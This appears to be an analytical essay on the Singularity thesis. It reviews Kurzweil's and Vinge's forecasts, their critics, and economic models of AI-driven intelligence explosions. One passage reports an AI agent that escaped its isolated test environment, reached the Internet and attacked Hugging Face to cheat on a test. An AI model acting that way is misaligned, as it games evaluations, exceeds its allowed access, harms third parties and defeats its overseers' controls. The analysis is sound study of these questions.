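Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near* raises a different problem with the loop. A chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant, but it can't make a mind more intelligent than its own. Some minds might be able to build only an equal, and others might build a more intelligent mind that can't improve on itself. The loop can run only if people can build a machine that can itself build a better one. People have now built machines that outdo them in parts of mathematics, which answers part of Kelly's doubt but doesn't show that those machines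 can build machines that outdo them in turn.

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) also addresses the strong claim in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He grants that some AI systems improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, repeatedly changes its own coding software and tests the results. But he compares self-sustaining improvement to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components but can't get those components to sustain one another. He also points out that AI systems learn by improving a score that people have chosen, and asks what score could have led a machine to discover calculus or evolution.

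Klainerman's question about new concepts is serious, but he sets a stricter condition for the loop than the thesis requires. He asks for a system that improves itself without continuing human help, given only computing resources, power and data. Progress could accelerate a great deal while people still did a small and shrinking part of the work. But if machines can't learn to invent new concepts, people will have to keep inventing them, and how fast they do so will limit overall progress.

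### Critics who expect infinity

Other critics attribute a stronger claim to proponents than proponents make. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, traces the name "Singularity" to the point where a mathematical function has "shot off toward infinity", and treats the rate of progress as that function. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann describes the Singularity as exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion. But Kurzweil calls the word a metaphor and denies that progress becomes infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

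Kelly used Kurzweil's chart of the shrinking gaps between key events to argue that the Singularity is an illusion. The chart plots the events by how long ago they happened. If events a thousand years ago came a hundred years apart, for example, those ten years ago would come one year apart. If the line is continued, the gap reaches zero today. Kelly argued that someone who drew the same chart in 1800 would have found the Singularity due in 1800. Ordinary exponential curves have a similar problem, since the latest stretch always looks nearly vertical. He concluded that the idea is meaningless because the Singularity is always near.

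Kurzweil replied that extending a line on that kind of chart is invalid, and that he had used the chart only to show that change had accelerated. He argued that the effects of exponential growth depend on the level it has reached. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand people cared. The later doubling from 10 million to 20 million had far greater consequences.

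Kurzweil's reply works if there is a threshold that doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, such as the point when machines become better than people at designing machines. Kelly's argument rules out any date based only on the curve's shape. It doesn't affect Vinge's version, which starts from the creation of a greater intelligence. Kurzweil also conceded that the singularity "is not a discrete event", so his choice of a single year is partly a matter of definition.

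### How proponents weaken the term

Altman also writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit". This is compatible with the thesis, because gradual changes can be enormous. But he also describes the singularity as a process in which "wonders become routine". Telephones and aeroplanes became routine too, so if that is enough for a singularity, the word applies to much of the past two centuries.

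Clark thinks it "evident" that the world is in the early stages of the singularity, but his definition requires only that people struggle to keep up. Mathematics arguably meets that condition already, since Kahn reports that people may need months or years to understand the proofs OpenAI released. It could meet the condition even if no AI system ever helped to build a better AI system. Kahn also attributes Clark's definition to Vinge, although Vinge required an intelligence greater than human.

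The claim that the singularity has begun is more likely to be true in the weaker sense, but it also implies much less. Kurzweil expected an end to disease and poverty because he expected machines to redesign themselves ever faster. If mathematicians can't keep up with AI, that alone doesn't show that an end to disease and poverty is any closer.

Unlike Pinker or Dennett, Mowshowitz takes superintelligence seriously, and he criticises Altman for not following the idea through. He points out that people already loved their families and swam in lakes in 1000 BCE, and plausibly 100,000 years ago, so Altman's reassurance that they will still do so in the 2030s amounts to a prediction that they will be alive. Altman adds that the decade will probably be wildly different in other ways, but he never explains how the two statements fit together.

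Altman expects people to adapt because they found new work after the Industrial Revolution. Mowshowitz objects that earlier machines were tools that made their users more capable. If a machine can do everything better than a person, it can do the new jobs too, except those that people value because a human does them. He gives a similar answer to the hope that people will merge with machines. In chess, a human working with a computer could for a time beat a computer alone, but eventually the human added nothing. The example is less convincing against Kurzweil, who expects people to enlarge their own brains instead of advising a separate machine.

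Mowshowitz also complains that Altman gives no method for solving the alignment problem. Altman wants users to have a lot of freedom within broad limits that society chooses. Mowshowitz asks how users can have that freedom if every system must also act on what people collectively want, and who would decide what that is.

Mowshowitz's criticism shows that Altman's calm conclusion does not follow from Altman's premises, but it doesn't establish that those premises are true. Mowshowitz expects the singularity to go past with a "whoosh" and leave people nothing to manage. However, he assumes that superintelligence will arrive and gives no separate evidence for that speed.

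### A test for claims about the Singularity

Four questions help separate the thesis from weaker claims: what sets off the change, how fast it will go and whether it will keep speeding up, which fields it will affect, and when it will happen. The table applies these questions to five statements.

| Statement | Trigger | Rate | Fields | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence will drive progress and create still more intelligent minds | Greater-than-human intelligence | Each step takes less time than the one before | All | Trigger between 2005 and 2030 |
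| Altman, 2025: scientists say they are two or three times more productive | Existing AI tools | A fixed factor | Some research | Already happening |
| Elon Musk, January 2026: "we have entered the singularity" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Already begun |
| Patrick and John Collison, August 2026: the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | January 1, 2026 |
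| Clark, October 2026: the singularity has begun | AI that does frontier science | Faster than people can easily follow | All of science and technology | Begun, with more in the next few years |

Only Vinge's statement matches the thesis on all four questions, though he gives no figure for the rate. Altman makes the fixed-factor claim, and Musk gives a date but no testable prediction.

The Collison brothers, founders of the payments company Stripe, made their statement in a letter to investors in which they also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". To explain the statement, Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year and that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service had more than doubled. A separate analysis of American census data found 20 per cent more one-person firms than in 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly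 flat. A useful general technology that lets one person do the work of several could produce all these changes.

Clark's statement comes closest to Vinge's. He told the IMF audience to expect all of science, not only AI, to speed up over the next few years, according to *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社. His claim covers a broad enough range of fields and gives a rough date. But science could triple its pace and then hold steady, and people could still struggle to keep up. To match the thesis, Clark would have to add that the pace will keep rising until present models of the future fail.

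## Where the dates around 2030 come from

Most dates for the Singularity begin with a forecast about computer hardware. The forecaster estimates how much computing a human brain does, then extends the past growth of computers to find the year they will match it. Vinge reached his range of 2005 to 2030 roughly this way. Kurzweil used the method in more detail to get 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. Others have fitted a curve to historical data and extended it until it becomes vertical. Those who said in 2026 that the Singularity had already begun instead relied on their judgment of what AI systems could already do.

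### Vinge's range

Vinge argued that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years because computer hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for several decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge named calendar years instead, because a forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely without being proved wrong.

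Vinge gave no calculation for his range. The closest thing to one in his essay is the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, from the 1992 workshop, that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's range is nearly the same, although he was forecasting a later event. He expected the software to need "lots of false starts and experimentation", and thought self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. By that reasoning, his range should have ended some years after Moravec's, but it ends two years earlier, in 2030.

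Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. The part of the retina that processes images weighs about 0.02 grams and detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. Moravec's experience with robots suggested that a computer needs about a hundred instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier, so if the rest of it works like the retina, a computer needs roughly 10¹⁴ instructions per second to match it.

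In 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed the level of computing power in Moravec's forecast. By his own measure, the hardware forecast came true near the early end of his range. But human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware, and the programs that now rival the best mathematicians took another two decades of work.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected hardware to keep improving because people use the best tools of each stage to build the tools of the next. He argued that this makes progress exponential, and that the money cheaper technology attracts raises the growth rate itself.

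As evidence, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but his line curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

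One equation for this kind of growth is dA/dt = kA log A, where A is the level of technology and k is a constant. Ord notes that Kurzweil found it more plausible than steeper equations that reach infinity at a finite date, because it was hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Under this equation, the number of doublings grows exponentially. If computers have doubled in power ten times by one date and twenty times a decade later, they will have doubled forty times after one more decade, which makes their power enormous but still finite.

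A single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then levelling off as it approaches its limits. Kurzweil argues that overall growth continues because a new technology takes over each time an old one reaches its limits. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe the result as a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the last, which together form a curve that doesn't level off.

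Kurzweil counted five such technologies in the history of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected that engineers would run out of ways to shrink transistors by 2019 and that three-dimensional molecular circuits would take over. Silicon chips still do nearly all the world's computing in 2026, and computing has kept getting cheaper without molecular circuits.

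Four successful handovers are a good record, but they don't guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil accepted this in his reply to Kelly, writing that anyone who extends an exponential trend must also check that technologies exist to support it and won't reach their own limits.

Another complaint is that Kurzweil chose his evidence to suit the law. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, says that he doesn't mention the many technologies that have broken the law. A reader objected that this criticism is much less useful without specific cases. Passenger jets are an obvious example, since they fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Such cases weaken the claim that all technology accelerates, but Kurzweil's dates depend mainly on computing.

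Computing has departed from the law too. Under the law, the doubling time should have fallen well below its 2001 level of one year, but by Kurzweil's own later figures it has averaged sixteen or seventeen months since 2005.

### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil began with several estimates of the brain's computing power. A model of part of the human hearing system implied about 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum implied about 10¹⁵. He used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by around 2020 and thought the software would take about a decade longer, so he predicted human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. He also bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

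Kurzweil dated the Singularity by comparing the computing power of machines with that of all humanity, which he put at 10²⁶ calculations per second (ten billion people at 10¹⁶ each). AI Impacts has reconstructed the rest of his argument from *The Singularity Is Near*, and the table lists the numbers.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
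| World spending on computing in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Calculations per second bought in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Calculations per second of all human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New machines compared with all brains | Equal | A billion times more |

Kurzweil's arithmetic is right. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy as much computing power as ten human brains have, and that the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing, up from about a hundred billion in 2005. A trillion dollars is a billion times a thousand dollars, so one year's new computers would match ten billion brains, roughly all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy that much. He thought specialised chips could raise the early-2030s total to as much as 10²⁹ calculations per second.

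The hardest step to justify is Kurzweil's choice of a billionfold advantage. He wrote that the early 2030s would not be the Singularity because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. But machines would by then be adding the equivalent of every human brain on Earth each year, which already sounds profound, and he also believed that they would use their computing power better than people do. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the early 2030s would not bring a disruptive transformation if the mid-2040s would, and suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive should already have happened. If a thousandfold advantage were enough, Kurzweil's curve would put the Singularity in the later 2030s.

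AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counted the computers made in a year when he should have counted all the computers in use. This error is small, because if production doubles every year, all the machines ever made have only about twice the power of the latest year's output.

The assumed speed of growth is a much bigger problem. For a thousand dollars to buy a billion times more computing in the mid-2040s than in the early 2030s, the amount it buys has to double thirty times in about fourteen years, or once every five or six months. At the pace since 2005, thirty doublings would take about 41 years.

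The crossing point in the early 2030s also moves later. Kurzweil estimated that a personal computer in 2005 could do a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, so reaching 10¹⁷ required a gain of up to a hundred million times. His later figures show a gain of about 11,200 times by 2024. If the pace holds, the rest will take until about 2040, and the billionfold advantage will come around 2080.

Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimates would hardly matter. He wrote that if simulating a brain took a thousand times more computing than he assumed, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. At the pace of improvement since 2005, an error that large would delay it by nearly fourteen years.

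Slower hardware doesn't show that human-level AI will be late, because developers can spend more on computers and better software gets more out of each one. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures even though, by these figures, a thousand dollars still bought far less computing than one brain does. Kurzweil may be right about 2029, but that would be a weak reason to trust the same method for 2045. He expected the software to come from brain science, while the systems that make his date look plausible learned from data.

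### Modis and the S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, thinks that the whole succession of technologies follows a single S-curve. Kurzweil had used Modis's list of 28 milestones, which runs from the Big Bang to the Internet, as evidence that change is accelerating. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) used the same list to argue that change will soon slow down.

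Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds to the world multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The complexity added is therefore ΔC = I/ΔT, where I is the importance and ΔT is the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, so a milestone followed by another after ten years adds ten times as much complexity as one followed by another after a hundred years.

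Modis then fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to these values. They described the past about equally well, except that the exponential was too high for the most recent value. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next ones in 2033 and 2078, with longer and longer gaps after that. Modis wrote that none of the exponential's five milestones had appeared, because nothing in the previous 25 years compared with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy.

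The exponential he rejected is steeper than anything Kurzweil proposed. Its gaps shrink by about half from each milestone to the next, so it predicts infinitely many milestones before about 2022. Kurzweil's rule that the pace of change doubles every decade also predicts too many milestones. If they were arriving once every fourteen years in 1995, the rule predicts about six more by 2023.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. It came ten years earlier than he had predicted by fitting an S-curve to a list of past milestones. He then revised the list, limiting it to human history since the domestication of fire, and fitted the curve again. He now expects the next milestone of this size in about 2050 to 2052, and the one after that between 2085 and 2092.

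His earlier curve had put the first milestone after 2033 in the year 2078. The new data and the early arrival of AI moved that forecast by more than 25 years. The S-curve may have the right general shape, but its dates are no more reliable than Kurzweil's.

Any such list also depends on someone's judgement. Modis took 25 of the 128 events in his new collection from ChatGPT, after checking and editing them. An acquaintance once told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and Modis wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. In 2012 he himself raised the objection that people remember recent events better.

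Modis now thinks that people forgetting older milestones can't explain his result, because his forecasts depend mainly on six milestones from the Renaissance onwards, a period too recent for people to have forgotten others as important. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about memory, but six milestones are very little evidence for where an S-curve will level off, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. In Modis's data, everything before the Renaissance fits a pure exponential.

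### Allen's "complexity brake"

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out their argument that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware, and that people could get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

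His main reason was what he called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they find more detail to explain and need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories for each further step. Progress therefore gets harder, whereas under the law of accelerating returns it should get faster.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, because Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil had answered this kind of objection more substantially in his 2006 reply to Kelly. He argued there that the brain's design must fit into the human genome, which contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once compressed, so the design would be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain.

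This argument limits how much information the design contains, but not how long scientists will need to work out what it does. A few lines of computer code can produce behaviour that takes years to explain. Kurzweil also cited the growth of brain research, where the resolution of scanners and the size of databases were doubling about every year. These figures measure data, and scientists can have far more data without understanding much more. AI Impacts concludes that settling the dispute would require better measures of progress in neuroscience.

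Allen may well have been right that brain science would move slowly, but progress in AI didn't depend on it. Developers trained systems on data instead, and they still don't fully understand the systems they have built.

### Dates from the shape of a curve

Kelly's objection that Kurzweil's chart of key events always points to "now" was based on a graph by Kevin Drum, a writer at the *Washington Monthly*, who had continued the chart's line through its last thirty years. The objection does not apply to the 2045 date, because Kurzweil did not read it off that chart. He compared a forecast of computing power with a fixed quantity, the power of all human brains, so the date is only as reliable as the threshold he chose.

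A century earlier, the American historian Henry Adams had tried to predict when an accelerating curve would end. As Fisher and Severini recount, Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, and in 1904 he proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology. He later extended it to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Vinge and Kurzweil had much better data, but like Adams, they believed a long trend would continue. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI are often about history, and less about the technology than they appear.

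Von Foerster's population curve, which became infinite on November 13, 2026, shows where such a date comes from. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give its form as N(t) ∝ 1/(t* − t), where N is the population, t is the time and t* is the critical date. On this curve, the population doubles whenever half the remaining time has passed. In 1960 about 67 years remained, so the next doubling was due in about 33 years, close to the real doubling time. The critical date is therefore the current year plus twice the current doubling time. When the doubling time stops shrinking, as it did for world population, the predicted date moves later.

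The date could remain very uncertain even if AI followed a curve of this kind. Li and colleagues studied a model in which improvements to AI arrive at random times, and arrive more often as AI gets better. They found that the uncertainty, relative to the time remaining, doesn't go away as the explosion approaches. In their model, a forecaster whose typical error is five years when ten years are left will still have a typical error of six months when one year is left.

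Their results make prediction even harder for a forecaster who doesn't know how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement. If the effect might be only just strong enough to cause an explosion, the explosion is still certain to come, but the average waiting time is infinite because a small chance of an extremely long wait dominates the average.

With a doubling time of four and a half months, the smooth version of Li and colleagues' model explodes after 11.5, 16.7 or 19 months, depending on how one defines "doubling time". They say these numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

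### Past forecasts and the 2026 survey

The table lists the main dates and the event each forecaster expected. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, published two more dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Position in December 2026 |
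|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Progress resembles a vertical line | 2025 or sooner | Missed |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | World population becomes infinite | November 13, 2026 | Missed; he meant the date as a joke |
| Good, 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | Before 2000, more probably than not | Missed |
| Moravec, by 1992 | Computers match the brain's raw power | 2002–2032 | Came true in 2005, by his estimate of the brain |
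| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By the end of 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Experts, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) | Open |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) | Open |

Moravec's forecast, which covered only hardware, was the most accurate. Good's is the only forecast of machine intelligence whose deadline has passed. It was wrong, but he had called it only "more probable than not", so one miss doesn't prove his judgement was poor. The list is also too short to show how reliable such forecasts are.

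The institute's medians are about twenty years later than Vinge's date for greater-than-human AI and Kurzweil's for human-level AI. Part of the difference comes from the institute's question, which was when AI would outperform professionals who are better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. A single occupation in which AI fell short would delay that date. Human-level AI would only have to do nearly all intellectual work as well as an ordinary person, and a machine could greatly speed up science while still being worse than good lawyers or teachers at their work.

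The medians are also conditional on the milestone coming this century. Someone who thought it might take longer would give a later date without that condition. But the panel answered in April and May, before OpenAI released its hundreds of mathematical papers in October, so some members might give earlier dates now.

### Statements that it has begun

Most of the company leaders who said in 2026 that the Singularity had begun gave no future date. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and said on a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", as Kahn reports.

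Altman's statements differ on whether the Singularity has begun. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, in an interview released on December 6 of that year, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which taken literally means that it had not yet begun.

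Altman may have meant different events. In December he described "full" recursive self-improvement as a button that people had not yet pressed, and he was not very confident that pressing it would go well. In July he may have meant the whole period of rapid progress leading up to that moment, but he did not explain the difference. He also told his interviewers that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, the year Kurzweil expects human-level AI.

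Just before the July statements, an AI agent that ran on two OpenAI models broke out of its isolated test environment, reached the Internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It did this to cheat on a test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about this and other recent advances.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove this. The agent was still trying to complete a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Jackson said that in a real singularity, AI would set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The Singularity thesis requires neither, since an obedient machine could also speed up technology beyond human understanding. But Jackson is right that the escape is poor evidence for the thesis. It showed that OpenAI's controls had failed,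 and a machine can get past its controls without speeding up technology.

People will be able to check Clark's estimate that full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. Even if he is right, companies and governments could delay using it. In the December interview, Altman called for governments to limit how far AI models may exceed human intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge believed that competition would defeat any such limit, and he made no allowance for one in his range of dates. If governments enforced a limit, the date of the Singularity would depend as much on their decisions as on any trend in computing.

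## How AI that improves AI could produce an explosion

The simplest model of an intelligence explosion is Solomonoff's thought experiment, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last and all of them happen within four years. The result depends on the assumptions that AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster and that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the one before.

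The history of chips contradicts the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of research. As Ord notes, engineers have needed more and more labour and money to keep computers improving. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, while the AI researchers still double their speed each time, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years instead of four. If each doubling takes twice as much research, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down.

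### The research equation

Economists describe the same contest between more research and harder research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Most recent models of AI research start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI research, A usually measures how efficiently software uses computing power, so if A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is.

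The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of the technology level A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so the growth rate halves if β is 1.

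A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain exponential growth. Jones explained the steady growth of technology by the growth of the population, which kept supplying more researchers. AI could supply them much faster. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is

L = CA

where C is the computing power that runs them. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

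dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the company buys no more chips, C stays fixed, and the percentage growth rate of A is (dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, every improvement in A raises this rate. Growth is therefore explosive if the returns ratio, r = λ/β, is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A improves.

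When r is greater than 1, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. This factor is constant and less than 1, so the doubling times add up to a finite total and A reaches infinity at a finite date. In Solomonoff's example, λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The equation already includes diminishing returns, as β. They are the most common objection to an intelligence explosion, raised by the philosopher David Thorstad among others. If ideas get harder to find, β is greater than zero, but an explosion can still happen if λ is greater than β. To rule one out, a critic has to show that the difficulty grows faster than the AI workforce can overcome it.

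The equation also leaves out the central idea in Good's argument, that the machines become more intelligent. In the equation, the AI researchers only become more numerous. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence and would presumably do some of both. He thinks nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

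### What happens with estimated values

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Jack Clark and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, put r at about 1.39 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates that two other researchers, Ho and Whitfill, had made from the history of three subfields of AI. With these values, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the last.

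Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months because that is roughly how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. The table applies their method and compares the result with steady growth.

| Doublings completed | Software efficiency (start = 1) | Length of the latest doubling, months | Total time if doublings shorten, months | Total time if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
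|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 40.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.03 (less than a day) | 18.9 | 90 |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so what would now take a year takes about five weeks. In the equation, the software becomes infinitely efficient after 19 months.

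Li and colleagues used the same λ and β but put the infinity at about 16.7 months because they defined "doubling time" differently. They took 4.5 months as the time a doubling would take if growth stayed at its starting rate. Growth speeds up immediately, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, and the later doublings and the infinity also come sooner.

The date is only an illustration and would be a poor forecast. The count starts only when AI systems do all the research on AI software, which they do not yet do. The starting speed is also uncertain. The 4.5-month figure measures training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the finished systems work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates, giving the most weight to what finished systems cost to run, and got a doubling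 time of about nine months. That would move Li and colleagues' date from 16.7 months to 33.

A λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, as if they never got in one another's way. Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the infinity comes after 23 months instead of 16.7. Whether there is an explosion depends on the ratio of λ to β, but the difference between them affects how soon it comes.

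Most of the doubt concerns r. Researchers usually estimate it by comparing two past growth rates. If software efficiency doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, r is 1.5. The estimates Tadepalli collected run from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, with 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision. Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

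Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true value of r could be lower or higher. Computing power grew quickly during the years these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. With a fixed stock of chips, r would then be lower than the historical estimates. On the other hand, most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the main training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting published authors, which could bias the result either way.

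These doubts matter because small differences in r near the threshold have very large effects. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for recent AI systems. With that value, the same β and an initial doubling time of nine months, the equation reaches infinity after about fifteen years, but it would never do so if r were 0.97.

### Why infinity requires ever shorter rounds

In the equation, AI improves continuously, and each small gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help develop its successor. Chan and colleagues note that a training run alone can take three months or more. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and his main result is that the generation time determines whether growth can reach infinity.

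Suppose each round takes three months and each new system's ability is the square of the previous one's. If ability starts at 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. After two years it is a number with 78 digits. It is still finite, and will be on every later date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen by then and each adds a finite amount. Under the continuous equation, growth this steep would have reached infinity.

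Singular growth requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, so the time per generation has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they all fit into about 1.64 years. Moravec found the same when he extended Solomonoff's example. A singularity follows if the speed of computers rises with the square of the number of generations, but not if it rises only in proportion to that number.

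If the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and the gain in each one can be small. Adding 1 to the system's ability each round would be enough, because the total would eventually pass any finite number. On Ord's analysis, whether growth is singular therefore has little to do with how much better each AI system is than the last, which is the focus of most discussions of an intelligence explosion.

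Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but this will probably soon stop producing gains if the system itself stays the same. Improving the main training of a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten these times a great deal, but each could still have a minimum.

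Li and colleagues proved a similar result for the research equation. They assumed that each improvement adds to the AI workforce only after a fixed delay, while new ideas become harder to find immediately. During any period as long as the delay, the size of the workforce depends entirely on software that existed before the period began. Because that software is finite, progress by the end of the period is also finite, and the same is true of each later period. Any fixed delay, even a single day, therefore prevents the software from reaching infinity, however large r is. The proof does not cover a system in which some improvements also feed back instantly.

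Growth is still extremely fast. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If software efficiency had doubled ten times by then, it would be about a thousand times its starting level. It would be about a million times its starting level 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times after another 6.4 months.

Kurzweil's preferred equation, dA/dt = kA log A, produces the same shape of growth. Ord suggests it could arise if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each researcher's contribution is proportional to log A, because researchers contribute a little more when they have more colleagues to learn from. In continuous models this outcome looks like a coincidence, because replacing log A with log A raised to a power even slightly above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time. But when improvement comes in rounds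 that can't become arbitrarily short, Ord expects growth to be super-exponential but not singular by default.

If each round also improves AI by a constant percentage, he expects growth to be exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, he expects the rounds to become shorter and the growth rate to climb. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally level off at some limit. Only the phase in which the growth rate climbs is an explosion in the mathematical sense, but the fast exponential phase after it could change the world more.

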